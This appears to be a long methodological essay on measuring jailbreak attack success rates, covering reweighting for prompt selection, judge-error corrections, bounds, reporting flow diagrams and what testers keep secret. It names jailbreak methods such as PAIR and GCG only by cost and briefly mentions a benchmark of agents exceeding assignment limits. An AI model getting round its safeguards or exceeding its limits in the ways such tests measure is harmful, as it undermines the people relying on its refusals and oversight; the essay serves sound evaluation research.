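A tester who knows the inclusion probabilities can correct for them. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 1,000 prompts and fails on 950. To save work, the tester keeps all 50 successes but only a random 50 of the failures, so the raw success rate in the new set is 50%. Each success had an inclusion probability of 1, and each failure had one of 50/950, or 1/19. Weighting each prompt by 1 divided by its inclusion probability gives

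weighted ASR = (50 × 1) / (50 × 1 + 50 × 19) = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

Each failure in the set now stands for itself and 18 discarded ones. The weights cancel the inclusion probabilities, which removes the covariance between success and inclusion that causes selection bias. The correction works even though the tester chose the prompts by their results. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the method in 1952. The version above, which divides by the sum of the weights, is named after Jaroslav Hájek.

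Weighting increases the random error if a few prompts carry most of the weight. Suppose a population has 5,000 requests on familiar topics and 5,000 on obscure ones, and a tester samples 100 familiar requests and 5 obscure ones. Each familiar prompt then represents 50 requests, and each obscure one represents 1,000. One more success among the obscure prompts raises the estimate by 10 points, compared with half a point for a familiar one. The usual formula for unequal weights, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives an effective sample size of about 19 for these 105 prompts.

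The correction can be large. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looks for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Its sample deliberately over-represents skills that come with scripts, which make up 40% of the sample but 11.5% of all skills. Weighting lowered the estimated share of skills with vulnerabilities from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated scan found in the whole collection. Each weight multiplies a factor for whether the skill has scripts by a factor for the website it came from. This is reliable only if scripts are about equally common on both websites.

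The researchers in that study set the sampling rates themselves, but most makers of jailbreak sets did not, so a tester would have to estimate the inclusion probabilities from recorded features of the prompts. Correcting with these estimates may remove little of the error. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning is faithful to how they reach their answers. The measured rate was about 58% on problems the model had solved correctly, but 50.7% on all problems. Reweighting the solved problems by their chance of inclusion, estimated from their number of steps, lowered the rate to 56.4%, or 55.5% with a more flexible method. This removed only 23–34% of the error, presumably because problems with the same number of steps still differed in other ways.

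Inverse-probability weighting has only been proposed for jailbreak prompts, but researchers have applied the same idea to models' answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers to StrongREJECT requests from an altered distribution and reweights them. For most requests, 1,000 reweighted answers gave nearly the same estimate of harm as 10,000 ordinary ones. This reduces the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model answers a given request harmfully, but it doesn't correct for how the requests were chosen.

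### Standardising across harm categories

Testers who don't know the inclusion probabilities usually do know each prompt's category. Epidemiologists use direct standardisation to compare death rates between places with different age structures. Applied to jailbreaks, it replaces the prompt set's mix of categories with the mix in the target population:

standardised ASR = sum over categories of (category's share of the target population × ASR in that category)

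The table applies this to the MLCommons category results for three possible populations. In the second and third populations, two categories each make up a quarter of requests, and the other nine share the remaining half equally.

| Target population | Unsafe answers, plain (%) | Unsafe answers, attacked (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 categories equal | 11.1 | 18.7 | 7.6 |
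| Half violent crimes and weapons | 7.8 | 18.1 | 10.3 |
| Half sexual content and privacy | 14.2 | 18.8 | 4.7 |

The weights change the measured effect of the attacks far more than they change the rate under attack. They also make the results less precise, because 48 of the 264 prompts carry half the weight. If results vary equally within every category, the weighted set is as precise as about 157 equally weighted prompts.

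Standardisation corrects only the mix of categories. If a set's prompts about violent crime are blunter than real ones, the rate for that category will be wrong in every row. MLCommons and some other benchmarks already use a simple form of standardisation by weighting categories equally. Standardising to the mix of real misuse remains a proposal, since outsiders have no reliable estimate of that mix.

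### Why a judge's accuracy depends on the answers it sees

Correct weights don't help if the judge marks the replies wrongly. A judge's error rates can vary between sets of replies, but testers often check it against human labels on one small set and assume that the rates will be the same elsewhere. Medical researchers found the same problem with diagnostic tests. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with the first report of spectrum bias, in 1978. They observed that a test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) could differ between groups of patients, for example by disease severity.

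Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when used where the disease is rarer. Leaving out doubtful cases can also make a test look too good. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* illustrates this by removing the 241 observations with intermediate antibody results from a random population sample, leaving 615 clear positives and negatives.

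Plain refusals are easy for a jailbreak judge to classify. Suppose a judge never mistakes a refusal for harmful help, but wrongly flags 30% of safe answers that don't refuse. If 80% of one model's safe answers are refusals, the judge's false-positive rate for that model is 6%. If only 20% of a second model's safe answers are refusals, the rate is 24%. The judge would make the second model look less safe even if both gave harmful help equally often.

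*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, one with refusals and one without. The set without refusals comes from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which removed answers with typical refusal phrases because they are too easy for most judges. The table shows the two judges that did best. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are real successes) with sensitivity.

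| | JailbreakQR | JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 | 330 |
| Refusals | Included | Excluded |
| Target models | 4 | 1 |
| Attacks | 5 | 8 |
| What counts as a success | Partial or full answer | Complete, clear answer |
| Share of successes | About 53% | 22% |
| JADES: accuracy | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| JADES: F1 | 92.5% | 89.3% |
| JADES: false-positive rate | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| StrongREJECT: accuracy | 89.5% | 93.0% |
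| StrongREJECT: F1 | 89.8% | 85.0% |

JADES had fewer false alarms on the set without refusals, although spectrum bias would lead you to expect more. Its F1 scores still fell, which Mu links to the smaller share of successes. The JailbreakBench judge shows how strong this effect can be. Its precision on JailMeter-Eva was 64.7%, and its published scores imply that it detected about 75% of successes and wrongly flagged about 12% of failures. With the same error rates on equal numbers of successes and failures, its precision would be about 87%.

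The sets also differ in their models, attacks and definitions of success, so the comparison isn't a clean test of spectrum bias. Scoring a single set with and without its refusals would isolate their effect. The language model a judge runs on may matter too. JailMeter reports 97.3% accuracy for its judge on its own set, but in Mu's test, where five of the six judges ran on the same language model, no judge exceeded 95.2%.

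*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found clearer signs that a judge's accuracy depends on the model under test. When 10% of the replies from 12 models were rechecked, agreement between the judge and humans was much lower for models with a high ASR (correlation −0.96). The judge's confidence was a poor indicator of this lower agreement. Small models had the highest ASRs and gave the most unclear replies, so model size could be the cause. Each model's agreement figure is based on only about 80 replies.

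### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let α be the true success rate, TPR the judge's true-positive rate (the share of real successes it flags) and FPR its false-positive rate (the share of failures it flags). In these symbols, the judge-error formula from Chouldechova and colleagues is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Solving for α gives the correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that this correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for AI judges, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

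Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe models, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. When α is 0.5, the ASR is the average of TPR and FPR, and an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR is 0.6. The judge must therefore have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Correcting each model with its own error rates gives the right answer both times:

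- (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50
- (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50

If the tester measures the error rates only on the first model and uses them for both, the second model's corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 73%. The correction then widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. Error rates do differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

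In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied this problem on ordinary test questions about mathematics and biology. In biology, TPR − FPR ranged from 0.09 to 0.53, depending on the judge and the model. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model before relying on a corrected comparison.

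MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model to limit the effect of judge errors, but this works only partly. Suppose two models have true rates of 2% and 4%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.10 on both. The measured rates are 11.5% and 13.0%, so the second model looks only 13% worse, although it gives harmful help twice as often.

### When the correction becomes unstable

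Because the formula divides by TPR − FPR, it magnifies any error in the numerator. A difference of 0.6 multiplies the margin of error by about 1.7, and a difference of 0.1 multiplies it by 10. If the difference is zero, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts provide no information about α. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates widens the margin further.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) applies the error formula to jailbreak results, using a TPR of 85.2% and an FPR of 9.6% estimated from 279 human-labelled answers. The table shows the effect the correction would have at those rates on a test of 500 independent prompts, including the uncertainty from the labelled answers.

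| Measured ASR (%) | 95% margin (points) | Corrected ASR (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±4.4 | 53.4 | ±7.8 |
| 10 | ±2.6 | 0.6 | ±7.0 |

At a measured rate of 10%, nearly all the flagged answers could be false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 8%. Adding prompts would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR, which the researchers estimated from 157 labelled failures. When a model is fairly safe, more human labels therefore improve the estimate more than extra prompts do.

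The MLCommons judge's error rates on human-labelled answers, a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 37.9%, can't be right for the benchmark itself. Using them to correct its overall rate of 18.65% gives an impossible result:

α = (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = −42%

Replacing this result with zero would imply that no attack ever succeeded. Maple and colleagues measured the error rates on 859 answers, which came from only 15 base prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models and did not cover two of the benchmark's attacks. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, but a single reviewer labelled the rest. If the labelled answers were harder to judge than typical benchmark answers, the discrepancy would be spectrum bias.

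*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, points out that even a measured rate of 0% doesn't limit the true rate without human labels, because the judge may be missing nearly every failure. If a judge detects a fifth of failures and never raises a false alarm, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 10%.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the success rate that humans found in a labelled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's rates on the full set and on that sample. In its simplest form, if humans count 20% of the sample as successes, and the judge flags 25% of the sample and 30% of the full set, the estimate is 20% + (30% − 25%) = 25%. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor, but it generally needs human labels for every model.

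Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use judge error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They adjust the limit for the judge's errors instead of correcting the measured rate. If the true limit is 5% and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the model passes only if the judge flags less than 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of answers, with a further allowance for random error. They tested this on data about toxic comments, hate speech and safety, so its use for jailbreaks is still a proposal. They also found that when the judge is inaccurate enough, a test that uses only the human labels is more likely to pass a safe model.

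### Applying a result to another population

A tester may want to use results from one population to predict the rate in another, such as the users of a new product. Epidemiologists call this transporting a result, and Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out formal rules for when it is possible. In the simplest case, the tester standardises to the new population's mix. If 80% of a new shop's forbidden requests are about bread and 20% about cake, the attack with success rates of 20% and 60% should succeed on 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28% of them. This requires several conditions:

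- The tester knows the new population's mix of requests.
- Within each group, the attack succeeds equally often in both populations.
- Every group in the new population also occurs in the original test.
- The model, its settings and the attackers' resources are the same.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. If customers of the new shop phrase their bread requests less directly, the 20% may not apply to them. The tester could also group prompts by directness, but only after recording it for the old prompts and estimating it for the new population. Golchin and Wetter's rewording experiment suggests that wording can matter more than topic, so standardising by harm category alone is risky.

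The condition is weaker when the tester compares two attacks. If one attack's success rate is ten points higher than the other's on both direct and indirect requests, the tester can ignore directness when transporting that difference, even though directness affects both success rates. Transporting jailbreak results to a described user population is still a proposal.

### Bounds when information is missing

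Weighting can't correct for requests that had zero probability of inclusion, because the formula divides by that probability. A strict screen excludes requests that any panel model answered, and every prompt set excludes harms that its authors didn't think of. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a similar limit for models' answers, where reweighting can use only the failures that turned up in the sample.

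The tester can still calculate how much the missing requests could matter. Charles Manski developed this approach for economics around 1990. Suppose the prompts represent a share c of the target population, and the attack succeeds on a share r of that part. The missing requests could all fail or all succeed, so

c × r ≤ true success rate ≤ c × r + (1 − c)

If the test covers 80% of the target population of prompts and the success rate in that part is 30%, the true rate for the whole population is between 24% and 44%. The gap between the bounds equals the uncovered share, so adding prompts from the covered part doesn't narrow it. That share is usually a guess, so it makes sense to calculate the bounds for several values.

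The same approach works for unknown category weights. The table uses the MLCommons results and ignores judge errors, random error and selection within categories.

| Assumption about the 11 categories | Unsafe answers, attacked (%) | Effect of attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 18.7 | 7.6 |
| Each between half and twice its equal share | 17.3 to 20.1 | 4.5 to 10.2 |
| Any weights at all | 14.8 to 22.7 | −2.6 to 15.1 |

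The average effect of the attacks is positive under the second assumption, but could be negative under the third if nearly all requests were for sexual content.

Sensitivity analysis can also cover selection that nobody recorded. Suppose prompts on which the attack succeeds were k times as likely to enter the set as those on which it fails. For a measured rate r, the true rate is then

r / (r + k × (1 − r))

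A measured rate of 50% becomes 33% if k is 2 and 25% if k is 3. If k is 19, as in the example of the 1,000 prompts, it becomes 5%. A tester who thinks that selection favoured successes or failures by at most a factor of two can report a range of 33% to 67%.

When comparing two models, the tester can calculate how much selection it would take to reverse their order. If the models have measured rates of 50% and 30% on the same prompts, their odds of success (successes divided by failures) are 1 and 0.43. The order would reverse only if k were more than 2.3 times as large for the first model as for the second. That could easily happen if the set consists of prompts that had already jailbroken the first model, but it is less plausible if neither model was used to choose the prompts.

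This kind of analysis is still a proposal for prompt selection, but a related benchmark already does something similar for judge errors. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports a lower bound that counts only the violations a program can verify. It also reports the rate with the judge's verdicts included, before and after correcting for the judge's errors. Suppose a program verifies violations in 10% of cases and the judge flags 20% of the rest. The unadjusted rate is 28%, but if the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.15, the corrected rate is 16%.

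### The objection that attackers choose their requests

These methods all estimate an average over a population. A security researcher might object that attackers look for weak points rather than choosing prompts at random. If a model refuses requests about weapons but helps with fraud, people can use it for fraud even if the average jailbreak success rate is low.

The objection is strongest for people who don't care which harm they cause. Most people who want harmful help probably have a particular aim, and someone planning a fraud gains nothing from a model's weakness on hate speech. People with a particular aim can still choose the wording, the attack and the number of attempts. A threat model can include these choices by assuming that each attacker uses the best available method for their aim. The success rate is then averaged over attackers' aims.

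Maple, Kumar and Tapwal measured something close to this for attack settings. Their union coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one tested setting succeeds. On Mistral 7B, the best of three templates for the PAIR attack succeeded on 69% of the 100 HarmBench prompts, while the three together covered 88%. For an attack that uses a code, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 81%, and all 36 together covered 100%.

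Part of this increase comes from having more attempts, over which the judge's false alarms also accumulate. A comparison with 36 runs of the best setting would show how much the variety of settings adds. Union coverage concerns the choice of attack, so the choice of prompts can still bias it.

A tester who worries about attackers changing their aims can report the rate for the worst category, which requires no estimate of how common each category is. But the result depends on how finely the tester divides the categories, and picking the highest of several uncertain rates tends to overstate the true rate for that category (the winner's curse). In the MLCommons results, intellectual property is the worst category under attack, with 22.7% unsafe answers, but it is less than a percentage point above hate, so the order could easily be chance. An attacker may also find a weakness that no prompt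 in the set covers.

Neither measure takes into account that some successes do far more harm than others. A severity-weighted rate multiplies each category's share of requests by a severity score before averaging the categories' success rates. Suppose 70% of requests are about fraud, 25% are for hate speech and 5% are about weapons, and a success on weapons counts 100 times as much as a success on fraud or hate speech.

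| Model | Fraud (%) | Hate speech (%) | Weapons (%) | Average (%) | Worst category (%) | Severity-weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 30 | 5 | 28.8 | 30 | 9.0 |
| Y | 10 | 60 | 10 | 22.5 | 60 | 12.1 |
| Z | 40 | 40 | 1 | 38.1 | 40 | 7.2 |

A different model does best on each measure. Y is best if the concern is how many harmful requests succeed overall, X if attackers will switch to whatever works, and Z if weapons dominate the potential harm. Z keeps its advantage over X only if the severity score for a weapons success is more than 47.5 times the score for a fraud success.

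Averages are standard in jailbreak research, and when results are also published by category, readers can find the worst category. Weighting categories by severity in the average is still mostly a proposal. Severity can also vary within a category. *Depth, Not Breadth* grades the severity of individual answers, and its lowest grade includes some answers that only restate the task but that the judge counted as successes.

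## What a report of jailbreak success should state

Most corrections for prompt selection need facts that only the tester has, such as how many prompts a screen removed and which models were on the screening panel. If the tester doesn't publish or at least record these facts, nobody can reconstruct them later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

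### What the published recommendations cover

Three papers give fairly detailed advice on how to run and report jailbreak tests.

| Subject | Chouldechova and colleagues | Beyer and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Define it with a threat model | Separate single-attempt from many-attempt rates | State the success rule and whether the rate counts answers or requests |
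| Attempts | Compare like with like, and repeat the plain prompts as a control | Match either the attack budget or the success rate | Match the number of responses, and plot success against budget |
| Judge | Report errors by model and by attack | Use several judges, and check about 100 answers by hand | Compare with human labels, and test for stability |
| Prompts | Check that complying would do the harm in question | Use the full set for main claims and a fixed subset for development | Give each request's text, source and category, and the selection rules |

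The papers agree most closely about attempts and judges, and the evidence there is strong. When Beyer and colleagues applied two common judges to the same 5.3 million answers, the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Nguyen and colleagues say a safety report should give the chance of at least one confirmed failure as the number of attempts grows. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want researchers to report results for every attack setting they tried. Across two families of attacks and three models, the success rate of the best single setting was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share of prompts on which at least one setting worked.

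The advice on prompts is harder to combine. If the full set contains harmless requests, as the 160 questions by Chu and colleagues did, running all of it keeps prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues would reject. A tester can follow both pieces of advice by running the full set and reporting the success rate with and without the doubtful prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to covering selection, since they ask researchers to state their inclusion rules and explain how they chose the requests. None of the three papers recommends reporting how many prompts each rule removed, which models' answers determined which prompts stayed, or whether any of those models was also tested. Without the count, readers can't tell whether a rule such as "we kept prompts that models refuse" removed five prompts or 5,000.

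### Flow diagrams in medicine

Medical journals have dealt with the same gap for decades. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report of a randomised trial should contain. For each group, the report should give the number of people assigned, treated and analysed, and list every loss or exclusion after randomisation with its reason. A diagram shows this flow. Researchers should also say which extra analyses they planned and which they added after seeing the data.

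In *STARD 2015*, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) also expect studies of diagnostic tests to include a flow diagram. They ask researchers to report how they found participants, for example through symptoms or earlier test results, and whether the participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series. They ask for these details because of the spectrum effect, in which a test's measured accuracy varies with the mix of patients tested. Jailbreak testing has a similar problem, because an attack success rate (ASR) varies with how the prompts are worded and which models have already refused them.

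The closest model for reporting how test prompts were selected is the diagram used in systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question, because the diagram starts with the source pool. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* recommends reporting the number of records found, the duplicates removed, the records screened, and the exclusions with their main reasons. Reviewers should also report how many records people excluded and how many a program excluded. In one of the paper's examples, the reviewers found 1,333 records, had 1,092 left after removing duplicates, read 34 in full and included six. Reviewers should also list studies that look eligible but were left out, so readers can judge the contentious decisions.

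How much such standards improve reporting is less clear. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials that found more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items in journals that endorsed CONSORT, but they note that this doesn't prove the endorsement caused the difference. After the first STARD checklist, reporting improved by a small amount, 1.4 items on average. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 articles in a radiology journal and found that fewer than 20% explained how the researchers handled indeterminate results or chose the sample size. Reviewers would probably need to enforce a checklist for jailbreak tests, and Beyer and colleagues want conferences to make such guidelines mandatory.

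### A flow diagram for prompts

Suppose a tester builds a benchmark for models trained to refuse baking requests. The source pool has 600 requests, 400 from an old public list and 200 newly written. The screening panel consists of models A, B and C, each of which gets every remaining request once in its plain form. As a table, the flow diagram would look like this:

| Step | Decided by | Removed | Left | Cake | Bread |
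|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source pool | – | – | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Exact copies | Program | 60 | 540 | 260 | 280 |
| Harmless requests | Two reviewers | 90 | 450 | 225 | 225 |
| Vague or impossible requests | Two reviewers | 50 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Answered by A, B or C | Models and judge | 200 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Attack or model failed to run | Program | 0 | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The last two columns show that screening removed a quarter of the cake requests but three quarters of the bread requests, so a balanced pool became a set with three cake requests for every bread request. Readers could not learn this from a written list of rules.

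The final row covers exclusions made after the set is fixed, which can also be selective. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues replaced invalid or incomplete attack prompts with prompts from another attack of the same type, and left one attack out of the analysis because the judge could not handle its output. Both decisions are reasonable, but if an attack tends to garble long requests, replacing those cases changes which requests it is tested on. Reporting the number of replacements by category would show whether that happened.

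Maple and colleagues publish much of what a flow diagram needs, including the sizes of the source pool, the shortlist and the final set. They also explain why they dropped a twelfth category, specialised advice. In that category, an answer breaks the rules only if it lacks a disclaimer, and an attacker wouldn't care about the disclaimer. The main omissions are the number of prompts that passed the first screening rule and the names of the screening models. They also don't mention the screening panel in their planned check for overlap with tested models.

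### A reporting table and how it changes the headline

Suppose the tester now measures an attack on model A, allowing ten attempts per request. The attack succeeds at least once on 120 of the 200 requests. Model A refused all 200 during screening, so the tester records a baseline of 0% and reports that the attack raises the rate of forbidden answers to 60% (95% interval 53% to 67%).

A compact table would have nine entries. This example assumes the judge makes no mistakes, so a real report would also need the judge's error rates for each model and attack.

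| Item | Entry for the baking benchmark |
|---|---|
| Target population | Forbidden baking requests, half cake and half bread, because the developer cares equally about both |
| Inclusion rules | Forbidden, answerable, and refused once by each of A, B and C |
| Overlap between building and tested models | Model A was on the screening panel |
| Distinct intents | 80 (30 for cake, each in five wordings, and 50 for bread) |
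| Fresh baseline | 3% with one attempt, 15% with ten |
| Attempts and success under attack | 20% with one attempt, 50% with ten |
| Results by category, ten attempts | Cake: 10% plain, 70% attacked. Bread: 20% plain, 30% attacked |
| 95% interval, clustered by intent | 40% to 60% under attack; 26 to 44 points for the increase |
| Results under alternative filters | See the next table |

The overall rates weight cake and bread equally to match the target population. The intervals assume a correlation of 0.8 between wordings of the same cake request. The interval for the increase also assumes that the attack succeeded on every request whose plain form the model answered.

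The claimed increase of 60 points falls to 47.5 when the model gets ten fresh attempts at each plain request, because it then answers 25 of the 200, or 12.5%. Weighting cake and bread equally reduces the increase further, to 35 points. The attack adds 60 points on cake but only ten on bread, so a developer who mainly worries about bread has much less to fear from it than the announcement suggests.

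For the last item, the tester calculates the same rates on a smaller and a larger set. The smaller set leaves out 40 of the final requests because the two reviewers disagreed about whether they were forbidden. The larger set restores the 200 requests that screening removed. When the tester makes ten fresh attempts on each of those 200, the model answers 115 in plain form and 140 under attack.

| Prompts included | Plain, ten attempts (%) | Attacked, ten attempts (%) | Increase (points) |
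|---|---|---|---|
| Final set of 200 | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Without 40 borderline requests | 7.5 | 42.5 | 35 |
| With 200 screened-out requests restored | 35 | 65 | 30 |

The increase hardly depends on the filter, but the rate under attack ranges from 42.5% to 65% depending on which filter is used. A fair summary would be that ten attempts with the attack succeed on about half of the requests that three models had refused, compared with 15% for ten plain attempts. For a claim about model A's safety, 65% is the better figure, because filtering removed many requests that the model answers without any attack.

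The tester should choose the alternative filters before seeing the results, or say which ones were chosen later. Otherwise the tester has three chances to find an attractive number. A complete table also doesn't make a set of prompts representative. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality, and a tester could likewise fill in all nine entries for a very poor set, though readers would then be able to see that it was poor.

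### The cost for academic groups

Most of the items in the table take little computing time. The inclusion rules, overlap and category results only require records, and the tester can calculate the clustered interval from existing marks once someone has grouped the prompts. A longer list of requirements could still exclude many academic groups, which can barely afford the tests they already run.

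How much computation a fresh baseline adds depends on the attack. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR, in which one language model rewrites requests for another, needs up to 60 replies from each model per base prompt. At 500 tokens (word fragments) per reply, that is 60,000 forward passes, not counting the judge. Sending the plain request 60 times would add 30,000, or 50%. The automated attack GCG needs 256,000 forward passes to produce a prompt that the tester then tries once. A matching baseline of one reply to the plain request would add about 500, or 0.2%.

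Restoring the excluded prompts takes the most work, since it doubles the number of prompts in the baking example. A random sample would be enough for a rough estimate. The tester could run 40 of the 200 screened-out requests and count each result five times, which would increase the original number of prompts by only a fifth.

Beyer and colleagues point out that small prompt sets are useful too, because cheaper experiments let researchers try more ideas. A group that can afford only 50 prompts can still publish how it chose them and limit its claim accordingly. This is better for the field than requiring thousands of prompts, which only large companies could afford.

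### What testers can keep secret

Publishing a jailbreak test in full can help people misuse models. It can also ruin the test, because developers can train on the prompts and tune their models to satisfy the judge. But withholding details makes it harder to check for selection bias. JailbreakBench requires researchers to submit their attack prompts openly, while Maple and colleagues withhold the names of the specific attacks, the transformed prompts, the code and the record of which attack they applied to which base prompt. They publish the judge's scoring rules and error rates but not its component models or instructions.

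They also withhold each model's results by harm category and attack type, in most cases until they can attach reliable margins of error. Each category has few base prompts, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict with no measure of its uncertainty, so any margin calculated now would leave out part of the error.

Two categories received closer scrutiny. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all models, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge is a major obstacle for attackers. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish results for individual models in future, because child-safety experts advised that these would be valuable to organisations responding to such abuse.

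MLCommons keeps the attacks, prompts, answers, human labels and scores, and gives authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to them instead of publishing them in full. Maple and colleagues report that a member organisation has so far reviewed the attack code under this arrangement. That is useful, but an outside audit of how they selected the prompts would be a stronger check on selection bias. An auditor with access to the records could recalculate the rates with other category weights or without borderline prompts, then publish only the totals.

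The need for secrecy justifies withholding the prompts but not the flow diagram, because an attacker can't use the number of prompts that a screen removed or the names of the screening models. A tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file before testing starts. This short code reveals nothing useful about the prompts but changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor can later confirm that the tester didn't swap prompts after seeing the results.

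If a category's result is too sensitive to publish for an individual model, the tester can withhold it, state the reason and give the category's average over several models.

### When a single failure is enough

Some testers only want to find out whether a model can fail. If a developer says that its model never gives out cake recipes, one confirmed recipe refutes the claim, however unusual the request was. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming, which they call an "existence proof", from their argument about ASRs. This kind of testing aims to find examples and unexpected problems, so a representative prompt set would often be a poor tool for it. A tester who suspects a weakness should search where it is most likely to be.

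The record of such a finding should instead include the model version and settings, the exact request and reply (kept private if they are dangerous), and a person's confirmation that the reply is harmful. The number of attempts is also useful, because the developer may need to respond differently to a failure on the second attempt than to one on the ten-thousandth.

The exemption ends when someone turns the findings into a rate or a comparison. "We broke all five models" is still a set of five existence proofs, but "Model A is safer because we found three failures in it and nine in model B" is a measurement that depends on which requests the testers tried and how long they spent on each model. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. If 50 requests drawn at random from a population produce no failures, a statistician can calculate an upper limit for the failure rate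 in that population. The same calculation has no clear meaning when a red team chose the requests by intuition, because nobody knows which population they represent.
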